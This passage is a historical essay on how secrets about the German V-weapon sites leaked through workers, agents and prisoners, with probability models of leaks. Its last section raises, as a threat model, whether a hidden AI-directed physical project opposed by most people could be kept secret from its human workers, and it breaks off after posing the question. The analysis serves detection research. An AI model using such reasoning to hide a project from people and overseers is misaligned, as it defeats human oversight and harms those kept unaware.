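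Jones gave more weight to a German general. On 22 March hidden microphones at Trent Park, a country house where the British held captured senior officers, recorded a conversation between Wilhelm Ritter von Thoma and two other prisoners. Thoma said that he had once visited a rocket testing ground, probably Kummersdorf near Berlin, where a major had told him that things would really get going within a year. Thoma had heard nothing of the project, so he concluded that it must have run into trouble. He did not know that the British were listening, so he had no reason to mislead them. Jones called this conversation "the crucial convincing pointer" in his paper of 26 June.

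German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* reproduces the summary of that paper. Jones's evidence came mainly from secret agents, prisoners of war and photographs. He concluded that the Germans had not planted this evidence and had been developing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde for some time. By then the British had also photographed a rocket there. Jones thought the technical staff would prefer to wait until at least the following year to use the weapon, but that Hitler was demanding its use within months. He saw bombing Peenemünde as the only immediate countermeasure.

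The next day Duncan Sandys sent the Chiefs of Staff a list of all the intelligence on the rocket, including reports from sixteen agents. When Churchill and his Defence Committee discussed it on 29 June, Lord Cherwell argued that prisoners would naturally repeat stories about a big rocket if the Germans had tried to build one, so the stories did not prove they had succeeded. Jones and Sandys rejected the idea of a hoax, and the committee decided to bomb Peenemünde.

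Porta Polonica mentions this decision directly after Träger's reports, which gives the impression that they led to it. Some accounts make a similar claim for Roth. Both claims are hard to confirm, because British summaries described agents by their reliability and left out most names and often the nationality. The workers behind the March report could have been Poles, Frenchmen or Dutchmen. Roth's letters could have contributed to Jones's paper if they arrived in early June, as Williams suggests, but by then the British had been investigating the rocket for two months.

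Peenemünde already appeared in the Oslo Report, an anonymous document that a German sent to the British legation in Norway in the autumn of 1939, so no worker discovered it for the British either. According to Porta Polonica, nobody ever found the author, but Bell identifies him as Hans Ferdinand Mayer. British intelligence departments doubted that the report was genuine and put it aside.

The Polish claim is strongest for the preparation of the raid. Bell, who is not defending any one nation's share of the credit, writes that the planners used information from Polish sources as well as many aerial photographs. The workers' reports, whatever their nationality, helped draw attention to the site, but the general's conversation was needed to make such reports credible, and the photographs were needed to identify a target.

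### The raid of 17–18 August 1943

Nearly 600 British bombers attacked Peenemünde on the night of 17 August and dropped about 2,000 tons of bombs. The raid was meant to kill the engineers in their housing estate and destroy the development works and the factory. Because of errors in marking the targets, many bombs fell on Trassenheide.

The camp had no shelters and hardly any firefighting equipment. Some of the men got out of the camp, but none reached the trenches just beyond the fence. Petersen puts the number of foreign workers killed at 500 to 600.

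Estimates of the number killed in the raid are close to 735. Porta Polonica counts 178 German staff among them, while Bell gives about 120 German employees. The higher figure probably includes wives and children, since Petersen gives 178 as the number of dead in the housing estate, where employees lived with their families. If 178 is right, about three quarters of the dead were foreigners. Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Bombing of Peenemünde* reports that 18 concentration-camp prisoners died in the raid.

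The bombs hit the workers at Trassenheide by mistake, and so many died because the Germans had locked them in. The planners knew they were bombing a building site when they attacked Watten ten days later.

The raid did much less harm to the people it was meant to kill. Petersen regards Walter Thiel, who was in charge of the rocket engine and died with his family, as the only irreplaceable loss. The assembly plant suffered only minor damage. Walter Dornberger, the general who headed the programme, later wrote that the damage to the works was surprisingly small. The direct delay was probably one or two months.

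The Germans continued to use foreigners for construction on Usedom. In October a typhus outbreak kept 1,300 Poles from working for almost a month. But the managers had chosen camp prisoners to assemble the rockets before the bombing began.

### Who wanted prisoners, and why

Albert Speer recalled after the war that Heinrich Himmler had recommended concentration-camp prisoners for rocket production because they had no contact with the outside world and did not even receive mail. Himmler may well have said this, and the argument fits how the camps worked. But Peenemünde documents show that the rocket programme's managers had already made much the same argument.

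On 12 April 1943 Rudolph visited the Heinkel aircraft factory at Oranienburg, where nearly 4,000 camp prisoners were working. In his report, he praised the arrangement because the SS handled everything except the work itself, which offered "greater security in terms of the demand for secrecy" than using foreign workers. He also liked Heinkel's practice of mixing nationalities on the shop floor, which made it harder for prisoners to form secret resistance groups. He recommended camp prisoners for Peenemünde and planned to fence in the plant.

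Dornberger reached a similar conclusion that month, apparently without knowing about Rudolph's visit. He proposed a closed operation with 2,200 skilled prisoners at the Rax works in Wiener Neustadt, another planned assembly site. The prisoners would live beside the factory so that one fence could enclose both.

The clearest evidence is from a meeting in Berlin on 2 June, where Rudolph and an associate, Jaeger, asked to replace the French workers at the production plant with prisoners who were not entitled to leave, "for reasons of secrecy and security". Heinz Kunze, the deputy head of the committee in charge of V-2 production, agreed at once and extended the replacement to all the forced labourers at the plant. When 400 French prisoners arrived from the Buchenwald concentration camp in July, the managers complained only that they were unskilled, not that they were French.

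Speer's version is therefore a believable account of the argument, but it misleads about where the idea came from. It was also convenient for him, because his ministry was responsible for arms production. The engineers told a similar story. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Engineers* describes how they first ignored the use of camp prisoners in their post-war accounts and later blamed it on Hitler, Himmler and the SS.

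The shortage of workers was also a motive for using camp prisoners, and probably an earlier one than secrecy. In October 1942 an official in the armaments ministry asked for Soviet prisoners of war for seven firms that made rocket parts, including 200 for the Zeppelin works at Friedrichshafen. The ministry replied in November that the mines needed them more urgently. In February 1943, two months before Rudolph wrote about the advantages for security, the Dachau concentration camp supplied prisoners to the Zeppelin works instead. Jaeger, who suggested camp labour for Peenemünde, was in charge of finding workers, and few sources in Germany other than the camps had any to offer.

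The shortage of workers explains why the managers turned to the SS, and without it they might never have looked at the camps. But it does not explain why they wanted to get rid of workers they already had, since replacing a Frenchman with a prisoner did not add anybody to the workforce, and the new man might need training. The managers were prepared to accept this so that nobody who worked on the rockets could travel home. If they had not been concerned about secrecy, they could have kept the French and added prisoners.

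The first 200 prisoners came from Buchenwald on 17 June. The Germans housed them in the cellar of the production plant and had them build the fence around it. By early August there were 600, and the managers were planning a camp for 2,500.

Even these prisoners were not completely isolated. Michel Fliecx, a French student who had persuaded the Germans that he was a skilled worker, spent his days inside the factory. Willy Steimel, a German prisoner, worked alongside civilians there and testified that their presence restrained the SS guards. Steimel may have been an SS informer, but Fliecx's memoir confirms most of his testimony. A sympathetic civilian could have carried a message out, as the Belgians' workmates did in northern France.

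### The underground factory

The raid gave the Germans a new reason to move. On 25 August Wernher von Braun, the technical director, chaired a meeting that recommended building the rockets underground with camp labour. The Germans went underground mainly to protect the factory from bombs, but this also hid it from aircraft. The prisoners lived under SS guard at the Dora camp beside the factory.

The first mass-produced rockets left the Mittelwerk in January 1944, and by March 1945 it had made about 6,000. Petersen estimates that as many as 20,000 prisoners died in the Dora camps. About 1,500 of them died when British aircraft bombed the nearby town of Nordhausen in April 1945, shortly before American soldiers liberated Dora.

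In theory, this arrangement closed most of the routes by which information had left Peenemünde. The prisoners had no home leave and could hardly write to a father in a network, as Roth had done. The factory launched nothing, so a farm labourer in the next village would not see or hear a test. But the managers' papers from 1943 show how much secrecy they expected from camp prisoners, not whether information leaked from the factory. Even if none did, the reason may have been that the factory was inside a mountain, not that it used prisoners.

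The Mittelwerk always had German staff as well as prisoners. Thousands of German employees moved there from Peenemünde to set up and run the factory, and the SS could not cut them off from the outside world as it could the prisoners. Suppliers elsewhere still had to make parts to the right dimensions.

The managers' plan also did nothing to stop leaks from more senior Germans. In August 1943 the SIS station in Berne passed on a report from a man in the German army's weapons office. He gave the rocket's correct designation, A4, and explained that the second weapon was a pilotless aircraft launched by catapult. Sandys considered the source unusually well placed and used his report to show that the British were facing two weapons. No foreign worker at Peenemünde is known to have distinguished the two weapons so clearly.

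The Germans could not test the finished rocket underground either. After the raid they moved the test launches to Blizna in occupied Poland, where Home Army informants lived under the flight path. During 1944 human sources gave the British details of the V-2's characteristics and how the Germans would launch it. Guarding the men who assembled the rocket could not keep this information secret, because other people had to fire it.

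## How the Germans tried to stop the leaks in 1944

Towards the end of 1943, General Erich Heinemann, whose 65th Army Corps was to fire the V-weapons, inspected a V-1 launching site and found French contractors and civilians working there. Zaloga's *V-1 Flying Bomb* dates the creation of the corps to 1 December. By then it was too late to keep the ski sites secret, because London already had the plans of Bois Carré and the bombing was about to begin.

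Heinemann pushed for a special service to catch the people who were passing on information. He also replaced the ski sites with launching sites that were to be built without French firms and would be hard to find from the air.

### The service at Arras

The service was headquartered at Arras and combined a counter-espionage post of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, with a military police unit and a special court. French intelligence officers later called it the guardian angel of the V-1s. From December 1943 until the liberation, its only task was to protect the V-weapon sites between the tip of the Cotentin peninsula and the Belgian border, along with the convoys that supplied them.

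According to Chemins de mémoire, the service had authority over every other German police force in its area, including the SD. It also took over prisoners whom the Germans had arrested elsewhere in France. These powers were useful against networks that operated across districts. A labourer near Abbeville might give his information to a courier from Paris, and an ordinary local police office could easily have failed to trace the courier beyond its own district.

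German military courts already operated in the region before 1944. Thiery (2012), in *Les spécificités de la répression judiciaire allemande dans le ressort de l'Oberfeldkommandantur*, describes four that sat permanently in the Nord and the Pas-de-Calais, including one at Arras. The courts used executions as a deterrent. In August 1941, after an attack on a railway line, the Germans shot Albert Bekaert, the first man they executed in the two départements.

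The V-weapon court kept its executions secret. It sat in turn at Arras, Lille, Paris and in Belgium, and never announced whom it had tried or the sentence. The fate of the dead became known only after the liberation, when searchers found disguised mass graves at Arras, Lille and Ivry, near Paris. The disappearances frightened people and probably also made it harder for networks to protect themselves. Members who did not know whether a missing man was dead or talking to the Germans could not tell which addresses were still safe.

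In the eight months of occupation in 1944, the Germans shot 63 people and deported about a hundred in these cases. About a dozen resisters disappeared without a trace, including Jacques Simon, who represented the Organisation civile et militaire on the resistance's national council. The service badly damaged the Organisation civile et militaire and its network Centurie, for which René Duchez had worked in Caen. It also badly damaged Alliance, Cohors-Asturies, Mithridate, Jade-Amicol and the Belgian network Zéro-France.

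Jean Cavaillès, a philosopher at the Sorbonne, had founded Cohors-Asturies. The Germans arrested him in Paris on 28 August 1943, and the secret court later sentenced him to death. Some accounts put his execution in February 1944, but Laurent Thiery, who also wrote the Chemins de mémoire article, gives 5 April. Thiery's date is more credible because he wrote his doctoral thesis on German repression in this region and has studied the records of the Arras service. The court's secrecy probably explains the disagreement. Cavaillès lay in a mass grave at the citadel of Arras with eleven other senior resisters, and his sister identified his body only in June 1945.

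The number of dead is a poor measure of how many leaks the service stopped. The Germans had arrested Cavaillès three months before Heinemann's corps existed, and the victims Thiery names were leaders of networks and movements, not men from the building sites. A network that lost its leader could lose touch with dozens of informants, but a labourer who had counted cement lorries was still on the site and could talk to somebody else.

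In October 1945 the French secret service concluded that the Arras post had made the areas it guarded "very difficult to access". It based this on interrogations of the post's own agents, who were not neutral judges of their success. British figures from the spring of 1944 only partly support this conclusion, since agents still reported more than a hundred suspected launching sites.

### Launching sites without French firms

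In late December 1943 Heinemann held a conference with the leaders of the flying-bomb programme. They did not expect the bomb or its launching equipment to be ready before late February, which left time to build something new. He decided that the ski sites and the four large V-1 bunkers were too obvious to use.

Zaloga writes that the conference planned to replace them with new sites. German engineer battalions would build these under very strict security, without French construction firms. The only concrete would be a base for the ramp, a floor for the building where the crew adjusted the compass, a small garage for preparing the bomb and some improvements to the roads. The Germans could make the metal ramp elsewhere and bolt it to its base. They would keep the bombs in caves and tunnels, and bring no recognisable equipment near a site until six days before the attack.

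| | Ski sites | Modified sites |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Largely French firms working for the OT | German engineer battalions |
| Bomb storage | Three ski-shaped buildings on each site | Caves and tunnels elsewhere |
| Building time | Eight weeks | Eight days |
| First reports from agents | By September 1943 | Early February 1944 |
| Type identified on photographs | Late October or early November 1943 | 26 or 27 April 1944 |
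| Planned maximum for the whole system | 2,000 bombs a day | 300 bombs a day |

The building times come from Zaloga. The British thought both types took much longer, about six weeks for a modified site, perhaps because they counted from the first clearing of the ground. Either way, there was far less to build, and so fewer deliveries for anyone to notice.

The simpler design also let the Germans do without foreign workers. The managers at Peenemünde had turned to camp prisoners partly for secrecy, but they still needed a large workforce. The simpler design took a few days of digging and concreting, which German soldiers could do themselves. In theory it gave up a great deal of firepower, as NCAP's figures in the last row of the table show, but the supply of bombs still limited the rate of fire more than the design did. Zaloga puts that supply at about a hundred a day in July 1944.

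The evidence that the Germans kept French workers away from the new sites is good but incomplete. Zaloga reports what the conference decided, but some battalions may not have followed the plan. His account also rules out French firms, but German units might still have used foreign labourers or prisoners to dig.

Bell, citing the war diary of Max Wachtel's Flakregiment 155 (W), confirms that the Germans took the strictest precautions during construction. A British record of 25 June 1944 includes a German's remark that even Rommel was not allowed on the sites. After the attack began, the London Reception Centre questioned French workers and former OT men who had helped to build launching sites. Bell does not specify which type of site, but most had probably worked at the ski sites, which had employed far more people.

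Local people could still see some of the work. The Germans often hid the new sites among farm buildings or in small factories. At La Maison de Bricqueboscq in Normandy, they strengthened part of a road with concrete where it met the drive of a château, and laid the base for a ramp nearby. Anybody who used the road could have noticed a concrete slab and a small bunker, but nothing there suggested a flying bomb, and a passer-by had no reason to be in an office where he could copy the plan.

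### Repairs as a decoy

French crews stayed on at the ski sites. Heinemann's conference decided that they should finish the buildings and make modest repairs after air raids, to draw attention away from the new sites. Bell cites three entries in the regiment's war diary for this deception, dated between 31 December and 6 February.

Two leaders of the rocket programme gave other explanations after the war. Walter Dornberger told the American official historian that Hitler wanted the building to continue because bombs dropped on the sites would not fall on Germany. Wernher von Braun thought the OT had kept building for a long time just to show that it could do so under heavy bombing. The diary is better evidence for the ski sites, because Wachtel's staff kept it at the time and neither Dornberger nor von Braun was in charge of the V-1. The three motives could also have coexisted, particularly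 at the large rocket bunkers.

The decoy repairs made the workers' access useful to the Germans. A French carpenter mending a wall at Bois Carré could truthfully tell a network that the Germans were repairing the site and that more cement had arrived, and aerial photographs of the new concrete could confirm his report. But he couldn't know that nobody intended to fire a bomb from there. The Allies saw large numbers of men at work on the bombed sites but, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, did not know whether the Germans meant to use the sites or only to attract bombs.

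### What agents could still report

Agents noticed the new building programme, and their first reports of suspicious work away from the ski sites reached London early in February, little more than a month after the conference. The weekly reports to the Chiefs of Staff that followed did not mention the agents' reports. Photographic interpreters did not identify the new type of site as a V-1 launching site until 27 April, according to Bell, or 26 April, according to Zaloga. They first spotted it at Belhamelin, near Cherbourg.

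London had agents' reports for about twelve weeks before photographs confirmed what they meant. For the ski sites, the gap between Hollard's September list and the first useful photographs had been only a month or two. The difference was partly due to the design, since three or four camouflaged huts in a wood were much harder to find than the ski buildings.

The British also had fewer aircraft to spare for the search. From May 1943 to March 1944 nearly 40 per cent of reconnaissance flights from Britain had gone to the V-weapons, but in the last months before D-Day most of the effort went to targets for the landings. Commanders ordered a third survey of the whole French coast, but NCAP reports that the interpreters had to search for the new sites on old photographs. This was a serious handicap because the Germans could build a site in eight days, so a photograph might have been taken before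 the site was built.

By 13 May the interpreters had found twenty modified sites. When the V-1 attack began on the night of 12 June, agents had named 110 places and photographs had confirmed 31 of them (28 per cent), but the unconfirmed reports were not necessarily wrong. A British air intelligence report of October 1944 credits agents with discovering 76 sites. If these were all among the 110, more than two thirds of the agents' reports were correct, but the 76 may include sites discovered after the attack began.

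*The Army Air Forces in World War II* counts 66 modified sites identified by 12 June. If that figure and the 31 are both right, the interpreters found about 35 sites without a matching report from an agent. NCAP gives a total of 156, which is hard to believe because the count was twenty a month earlier. That total probably includes the 96 ski sites, which would leave 60.

Władysław Ważny, a Polish officer, led one of the networks that searched for launching sites in 1944, with help from the large Polish community in northern France. Popular accounts credit his network with locating more than 160 sites. These cannot all have been modified sites found before the attack, because agents of all networks together had named only 110 places by then. The number could still be correct if it includes ski sites, villages that two informants reported separately, or sites that his network found during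 the bombardment that summer. Bell does not break the totals down by network, so they do not show how many of the 110 places Ważny's network named. Because only 31 reports were confirmed, his network can have contributed at most that many of the sites confirmed before 12 June.

### Why London kept bombing the ski sites

The British left the modified sites almost entirely alone even after finding them. On 2 May the Chiefs of Staff made the search for the new sites a priority, and eleven days later they received a report that the Germans had "embarked on a new building programme". Bombers had permission to attack some of the sites, but after one unsuccessful attempt they dropped no more bombs on them until the V-1 attack was under way.

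Bell gives several reasons. The new sites were poor targets, many were unfinished, and analysts expected bombing them to do little damage. The ski sites seemed capable of a much higher rate of fire. The commanders were busy preparing the invasion and were reluctant to change a target list they had already spent so much effort on. Bell also thinks the analysts may have settled on an answer too early and stopped questioning it.

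British ministers also pressed for heavier bombing of the ski sites and the large bunkers. The secretary of the War Cabinet told General Eisenhower, the supreme Allied commander, of their wishes on 18 April, nine days before the new type was identified. The next day Eisenhower's deputy gave V-weapon targets priority "for the time being" over all other air operations. The Allies dropped 7,500 tons of bombs on such targets in April, compared with 4,150 in March. An official history published by the U.S. Department of Defense attributes these decisions partly to morale and politics, since British leaders were appalled that the Germans might still bombard London so late in the war.

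American air commanders objected that this was taking too many bombers away from Germany and from the preparations for the landings. Their tests in Florida on copies of the ski sites had shown that low-flying fighters with heavy bombs could destroy the sites with the fewest resources. Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the air forces for the invasion, insisted on high-altitude bombers because he thought German anti-aircraft guns made low attacks too dangerous. If the Americans were right, the Allies used more resources on the decoy than they needed to.

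By the end of March the regiment had listed 73 of the 96 ski sites in its diary as destroyed or at least moderately damaged. The bombers were therefore often returning to sites they had already hit, partly because the French crews kept repairing them.

Before late April, the British had some justification for continuing to target the ski sites, since they had only unconfirmed reports of an alternative and the Germans could still have gone back to them. That justification became much weaker once photographs showed the modified sites. In the six and a half weeks between this identification and the first launches, Allied decisions were the modified sites' main protection. German secrecy had delayed their discovery, and the British had added to the delay by giving the February reports so little weight.

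The Germans hid the bomb stores more successfully. The new system depended on three underground depots, which the British had not discovered. The British went on bombing the original supply depots, on which they had dropped 293 tons by 12 June. At the modified sites, the Germans seem to have prevented a leak of drawings like the one at Bois Carré. The Arras service and the absence of French draughtsmen and contractors took effect at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

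The bombs were harder to hide once the Germans had to move them. In June, when equipment was on its way to the sites, a Belgian agent reported a train in Ghent with 33 wagons, each carrying three "rockets". It was bound for Tourcoing, just across the French border, and five more trains were to follow. Ghent was outside the area that the Arras service guarded.

British intelligence connected the report with the V-1. Bad weather had kept reconnaissance aircraft away for a week, but they now found hurried activity at the modified sites. On 12 June officials in London concluded that the Germans were preparing to use the sites soon, and the first flying bombs came that night. Air Marshal Hill, the air defence commander, later said that these reports had not reached him in time, but that they would not have changed his plan, which was already complete.

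## What the cases have in common and where they differ

British files and post-war accounts cover some of these sources in far more detail than others, so several cells in the table are empty or uncertain.

| Source | Job and legal status | Movement | Information | Route out | Confirmation | Use | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duchez, Caen | Decorator; contractor | Free | Plan of the coastal defences | Network, then boat | Later photographs and reports | Background for the landings | Survived |
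| Brunet, Caen | Owner of a copying shop; contractor | Free | Copies of army plans | Train to Paris | Not known | Not known | Shot, 1943 |
| Dobert, near Caen | OT worker; resister hired by the OT | Free | Building work, positions, troops | Local resistance | Not known | Updating earlier plans | Shot, 1943 |
| Stosskopf, Lorient | Engineer; French navy employee | Free | Submarine movements and repairs | Vichy, later Alliance's radios | Possible from deciphered signals | Unclear | Killed, 1944 |
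| Comps, Bois Carré | Draughtsman; planted by Agir | Free | Copied site plans | Hollard, to Switzerland | Photographs | Explaining and bombing the ski sites | Not known |
| Unnamed Belgian, Dunkirk | Not known | Could travel home | Concrete platforms, a rumour about guns | Belgian network | None known | None known | Not known |
| Service Clarence's informants, Watten | Not known | Not known | Bomb damage, deaths, repairs | Belgian network | Photographs | Judging the raids | Not known |
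| Foreign workers, Peenemünde | Labourers; mostly forced | Island camp, some home leave | Rocket tests, rough dimensions | Trusted SIS source | Captured general, photographs | Part of the case for the raid | Not known |
| Roth, Peenemünde | Worker; exiled there by the Germans | Confined, but could write | Noise of the tests | Letters to his father | Not known | Unclear | Killed, 1945 |
| Szreder, Usedom | Driver; volunteer sent by the Home Army | Free outside the research centre | Camps, talk of "air torpedoes" | Home Army | Not known | Not known | Not known |
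| Mittelwerk prisoners | Camp prisoners | None | Nothing known | – | – | – | Many died |

### Documents and observations

Duchez, Brunet and Comps, who supplied German drawings, could all go where they liked after work. Duchez and Brunet were contractors, and a network had planted Comps as a draughtsman. Stosskopf mostly carried figures in his head, but he also took early designs for the submarine shelters to Vichy. No conscripted worker or prisoner in the table supplied a drawing. The foreign workers at Peenemünde passed on what they had seen and heard, and some of it was wrong.

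Being able to go home does not fully explain this difference. Szreder could move around Usedom and Roth could send letters, so both could reach a network, but neither had access to documents. A prisoner who worked with plans but had no way to send them would have left no trace in the British files, so we cannot tell from the table how many such men there were.

Comps's case is also weak evidence about other draughtsmen. Agir put him in that job to obtain the plans, so his success does not show how many ordinary draughtsmen were willing to copy them.

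London sometimes needed the name of a village more than it needed documents, because it had to find the site first. A labourer could supply that name.

The Germans seldom caught these people collecting information. Infiltrators exposed Brunet and Hollard, and the Germans traced Stosskopf largely through other members of Alliance. For these men, getting the information to London was more dangerous than obtaining it.

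### A simple model of a leak

Suppose that a site has N workers, that each of them tries to report with probability p, and that each attempt reaches London with probability q. The chance that a given worker's report arrives is pq. If the workers act independently, the chance that no report arrives at all is (1 − pq)^N, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − pq)^N.

If one worker in a thousand tries to report (p = 0.001) and one attempt in five succeeds (q = 0.2), the chance of a leak from a site with 1,000 workers is about 18 per cent. If ten such sites share one design, any of 10,000 workers can give it away, and the chance rises to about 86 per cent. These numbers only illustrate how the formula behaves, because nobody has the data to estimate p or q.

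The ski sites were an extreme case of building to one design, but D-Day Overlord notes that the OT also used standard designs for its coastal fortifications and adapted them to the terrain.

The next table keeps p at 0.001 and varies q. Its last column uses 40,000 workers, roughly the number who were building or repairing launching sites in France in October 1943.

| Chance that an attempt gets through (q) | 1,000 workers | 10,000 workers | 40,000 workers |
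|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 86% | Over 99% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 18% | 55% |
| 0.002 | 0.2% | 2% | 8% |

A tenfold cut in q offsets a tenfold increase in the workforce, so the Germans could keep a large project fairly secret if they cut off its workers thoroughly enough, as they tried to do at the Mittelwerk. An account published by Pierresvives, the Montpellier centre that houses the Hérault archives, describes two shifts of 7,000 to 8,000 prisoners in the Mittelwerk tunnels. With 15,000 workers, the formula gives a 95 per cent chance of a leak when q is 0.2, but only 3 per cent when q is 0.002.

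The formula treats p and q alike, so halving the number of workers who try has almost the same effect as halving the number who succeed. German measures often affected both. A secret court could frighten a labourer into silence and remove the courier who would have carried his report.

N depends on what the secret is. Everyone on a site knew its location, but perhaps only ten people could get at the plans. With ten people at each site and the original values of p and q, the chance that a plan leaks is 0.2 per cent at one site and 2 per cent across ten sites. A network could improve these odds by planting its own man, since someone like Comps was almost certain to try to get the plans.

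One report might also not have been enough, because British officers looked for confirmation. With the original numbers, the chance of at least two reports is under 2 per cent at one site and 59 per cent across ten sites.

The weakest assumption is that the workers act independently, because many reports went through the same courier or radio operator. Suppose an informer has an even chance of breaking the only network in a district. If he succeeds, no reports get through, and if he fails, q is 0.4. The average q is still 0.2, but the chance of at least one report from the ten sites falls from 86 to 49 per cent. Adding more workers would barely help, because none of them could report if the network were broken.

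Shared fear can have a similar effect on p. After an execution or a disappearance, everyone on a site may decide to keep quiet at the same time. Reprisals may also make some people more willing to take risks, though neither effect can be measured here. One report can also lead to others, as Hollard's did once London took an interest. Reports therefore tended to come in clusters, and a large number of them did not necessarily mean that many workers were willing to talk.

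### Grimes's model and its critics

David Robert Grimes built a better-known model of leaks in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to test whether thousands of people could have kept secrets such as a faked moon landing. He assumed that those involved mostly try to conceal the secret and that a single leak is enough to expose it.

In Grimes's model, p is the chance that one person gives the secret away in a year. For a group of N people, he set the expected number of leaks a year at φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. The chance of exposure within t years is then 1 − e^(−tφ). Unlike the simple formula above, this one includes time, so the chance of exposure rises the longer the secret has to be kept.

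Grimes estimated p from three American scandals, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out.

| Scandal | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
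| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest of these values, a group of about 2,500 people can keep a secret for five years with a risk of exposure under 5 per cent. For ten years, the limit is 1,257 people.

For 40,000 workers over six months, the formula gives a chance of exposure of about 7 per cent with Grimes's lowest p and 39 per cent with his highest. In fact Hollard had a list of ski sites within about two months of the start of work. The result is low partly because Grimes's p describes people who mostly want to keep the secret, whereas many of the OT's workers wanted Germany to lose. It is also low because φ is a probability, so the formula never allows more than one expected leak a year, however many people know, and cannot give more than 39 per cent over six months. If the expected number of leaks a year were N times p, the highest p would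 give over 99 per cent. The limit matters less for secrets that have to last decades. Grimes kept the same term in a later article, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out a different error in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Some of the curves for shrinking groups showed a decline over time in the chance that a secret had already come out, which is impossible. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) changed the equation and noted that his main results still stood because they assumed a group of constant size. Another reader objected that three cases were too few, especially as one value of p was more than fifty times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

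The philosopher Kurtis Hagen raised broader objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He argues that Grimes used only secrets that had come out, although nobody knows how many never did, which probably makes p too high. He also argues that Grimes counted the staff of whole institutions when far fewer people could have known the secret, which makes p too low. Nobody can tell which error is larger. The same problem of whom to count arises on a building site, where many more people know the location than know the purpose.

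Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's criticism that none of the three scandals was exposed by a conspirator. Hagen replies that the people who exposed them did at least work for the institutions concerned. This makes them more like a French carpenter at a ski site, who was on the inside without having agreed to keep anything secret.

A further objection is that a leak need not expose a secret, because people may not believe it, as happened with the Oslo Report. In *Scientific Intelligence*, a 1947 lecture reprinted by the CIA, R. V. Jones thought that intelligence succeeded only when it persuaded someone to take the right countermeasures. He also recalled that many volunteers came forward at times of alarm and that much of what they offered was useless. According to Bell, by the end of September 1943 the British had 159 SIS reports on the new weapons, 35 from prisoners of war and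 37 from diplomats. A true report from a labourer had to stand out among these.

Reports could seem to confirm one another when they came from the same source. In October 1943 British officers questioned a prisoner from North Africa about rockets and found that he was only repeating what a British interrogator there had told him. Building workers posed a similar risk, because five men might all report the same camp rumour.

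Hagen also discusses the philosopher David Coady's argument that many conspiracies succeed even if they are exposed later, because they need secrecy only for a time. The Germans needed to hide a launching site only until it could fire. Agents reported the modified sites months before then, but the Germans could still use them.

### Whose stories survived

The British files seldom name the people behind a report. Bell describes Jeannie Rousseau, who reported on the flying-bomb regiment, as one of the few informants whom historians can now identify clearly. R. V. Jones learned her name only in the 1970s, and one book on the V-weapons refers to her as "he". The SIS protected its sources even from other British services. In August 1943 it refused to give the officers in charge of interrogating prisoners direct access to agents' reports on rockets.

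Most of the known names come from the people themselves, their families and comrades, or German trial files. A labourer who told a neighbour about a gun pit usually left no such record, even if his information reached London. A man who looked for a network and never found one left no record either. German courts recorded some failures, but only those of people who were caught. The known cases therefore probably make success look more common than it was.

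Later accounts also exaggerated the successes, as with Duchez's map and Hollard's reports. Resisters wanted recognition for dead comrades, and generals praised their allies.

Other errors came from copying. According to Bell, even the official historian Harry Hinsley mistakenly wrote that General von Thoma and another captured general first met on the day of their bugged conversation about rockets. Other writers relied on shortened versions of the transcript and did not know that a naval officer was also in the room.

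Reports from workers could change in the same way. Bell could not find the original March 1943 report from the Peenemünde workers. A summary from that April, as he describes it, does not give the rocket's dimensions, but Sandys's June list does. The workers may have supplied the measurements later, or the first summary may have left them out. Any difference between the workers' reported figures and the real rocket could therefore come from the people who copied the report as well as from the workers' eyesight.

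### Why most workers stayed silent

Nobody seems to have estimated what share of the workers reported anything, and even the size of the workforce is uncertain. Unifrance's *Le Mur de l'Atlantique*, a summary of a documentary film, gives a figure of nearly 300,000 for those who worked on the Atlantic Wall, willingly or not. Memotransfront's *Organisation Todt*, a page on a Saarland University website, puts the whole OT at about 1.5 million workers in late autumn 1944, but by then the Germans had lost most of France.

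Probably only a small share of the Wall's workers supplied intelligence. Even if all of Alliance's 2,000 or so members had worked there, they would have made up less than 1 per cent of the workforce, and many had other jobs. Counting other networks, and informants who never joined one, would raise the figure. A small share would fit with Lemmes's finding that outright resistance was rare among construction firms, though owners and labourers faced different choices.

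Fear is the most obvious reason for the silence. A worker knew that the Germans shot spies and that the man asking him questions might be a German agent. His family was also in danger, as the arrest and deportation of Odette Duchez showed.

Many also had reasons to keep their jobs. In his book on the OT in France and Italy, Lemmes examines incentives as well as force and describes OT work as often "the choice of the lesser evil". A young Frenchman with a job on the coast earned a wage and avoided being sent to Germany. If he disliked the Germans, he could work slowly or run away without having to trust a stranger, and running away also got him off the site.

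Other workers had nobody to pass information to. Networks in Normandy grew by recruiting friends of friends, which kept out informers but also left out the Poles, Spaniards and Soviet prisoners on the same sites. A labourer might also not realise that a thick wall or a patch of concrete was worth reporting, because few had anyone to explain what London wanted to know.

In the summer of 1944 the London Reception Centre questioned building workers who had reached England, which made them untypical. They talked once they were safe and somebody asked, so danger or the lack of a contact had probably stopped any who had never reported before.

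## Would an AI-directed project leak through its human workers?

Suppose an AI system plans and manages a large physical project whose purpose most people would oppose. Until robots can do all the manual work, the system has to hire, persuade or compel people to do some of it. Would one of those workers reveal the project early enough for somebody to stop it? Nobody knows of such a project, so the evidence comes from the wartime cases, the small jobs that AI systems already give to people, and research from 2025 and 2026 on what more capable systems could do.

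The project might serve the AI system's own purpose or that of a few people who control the system. In either case, a leak could reveal the site's location, its purpose or who is in charge. Workers in occupied France knew they were building for the enemy, but people building for an AI system might think they were working for an ordinary company and would then have no reason to report the work.

### Thousands of builders

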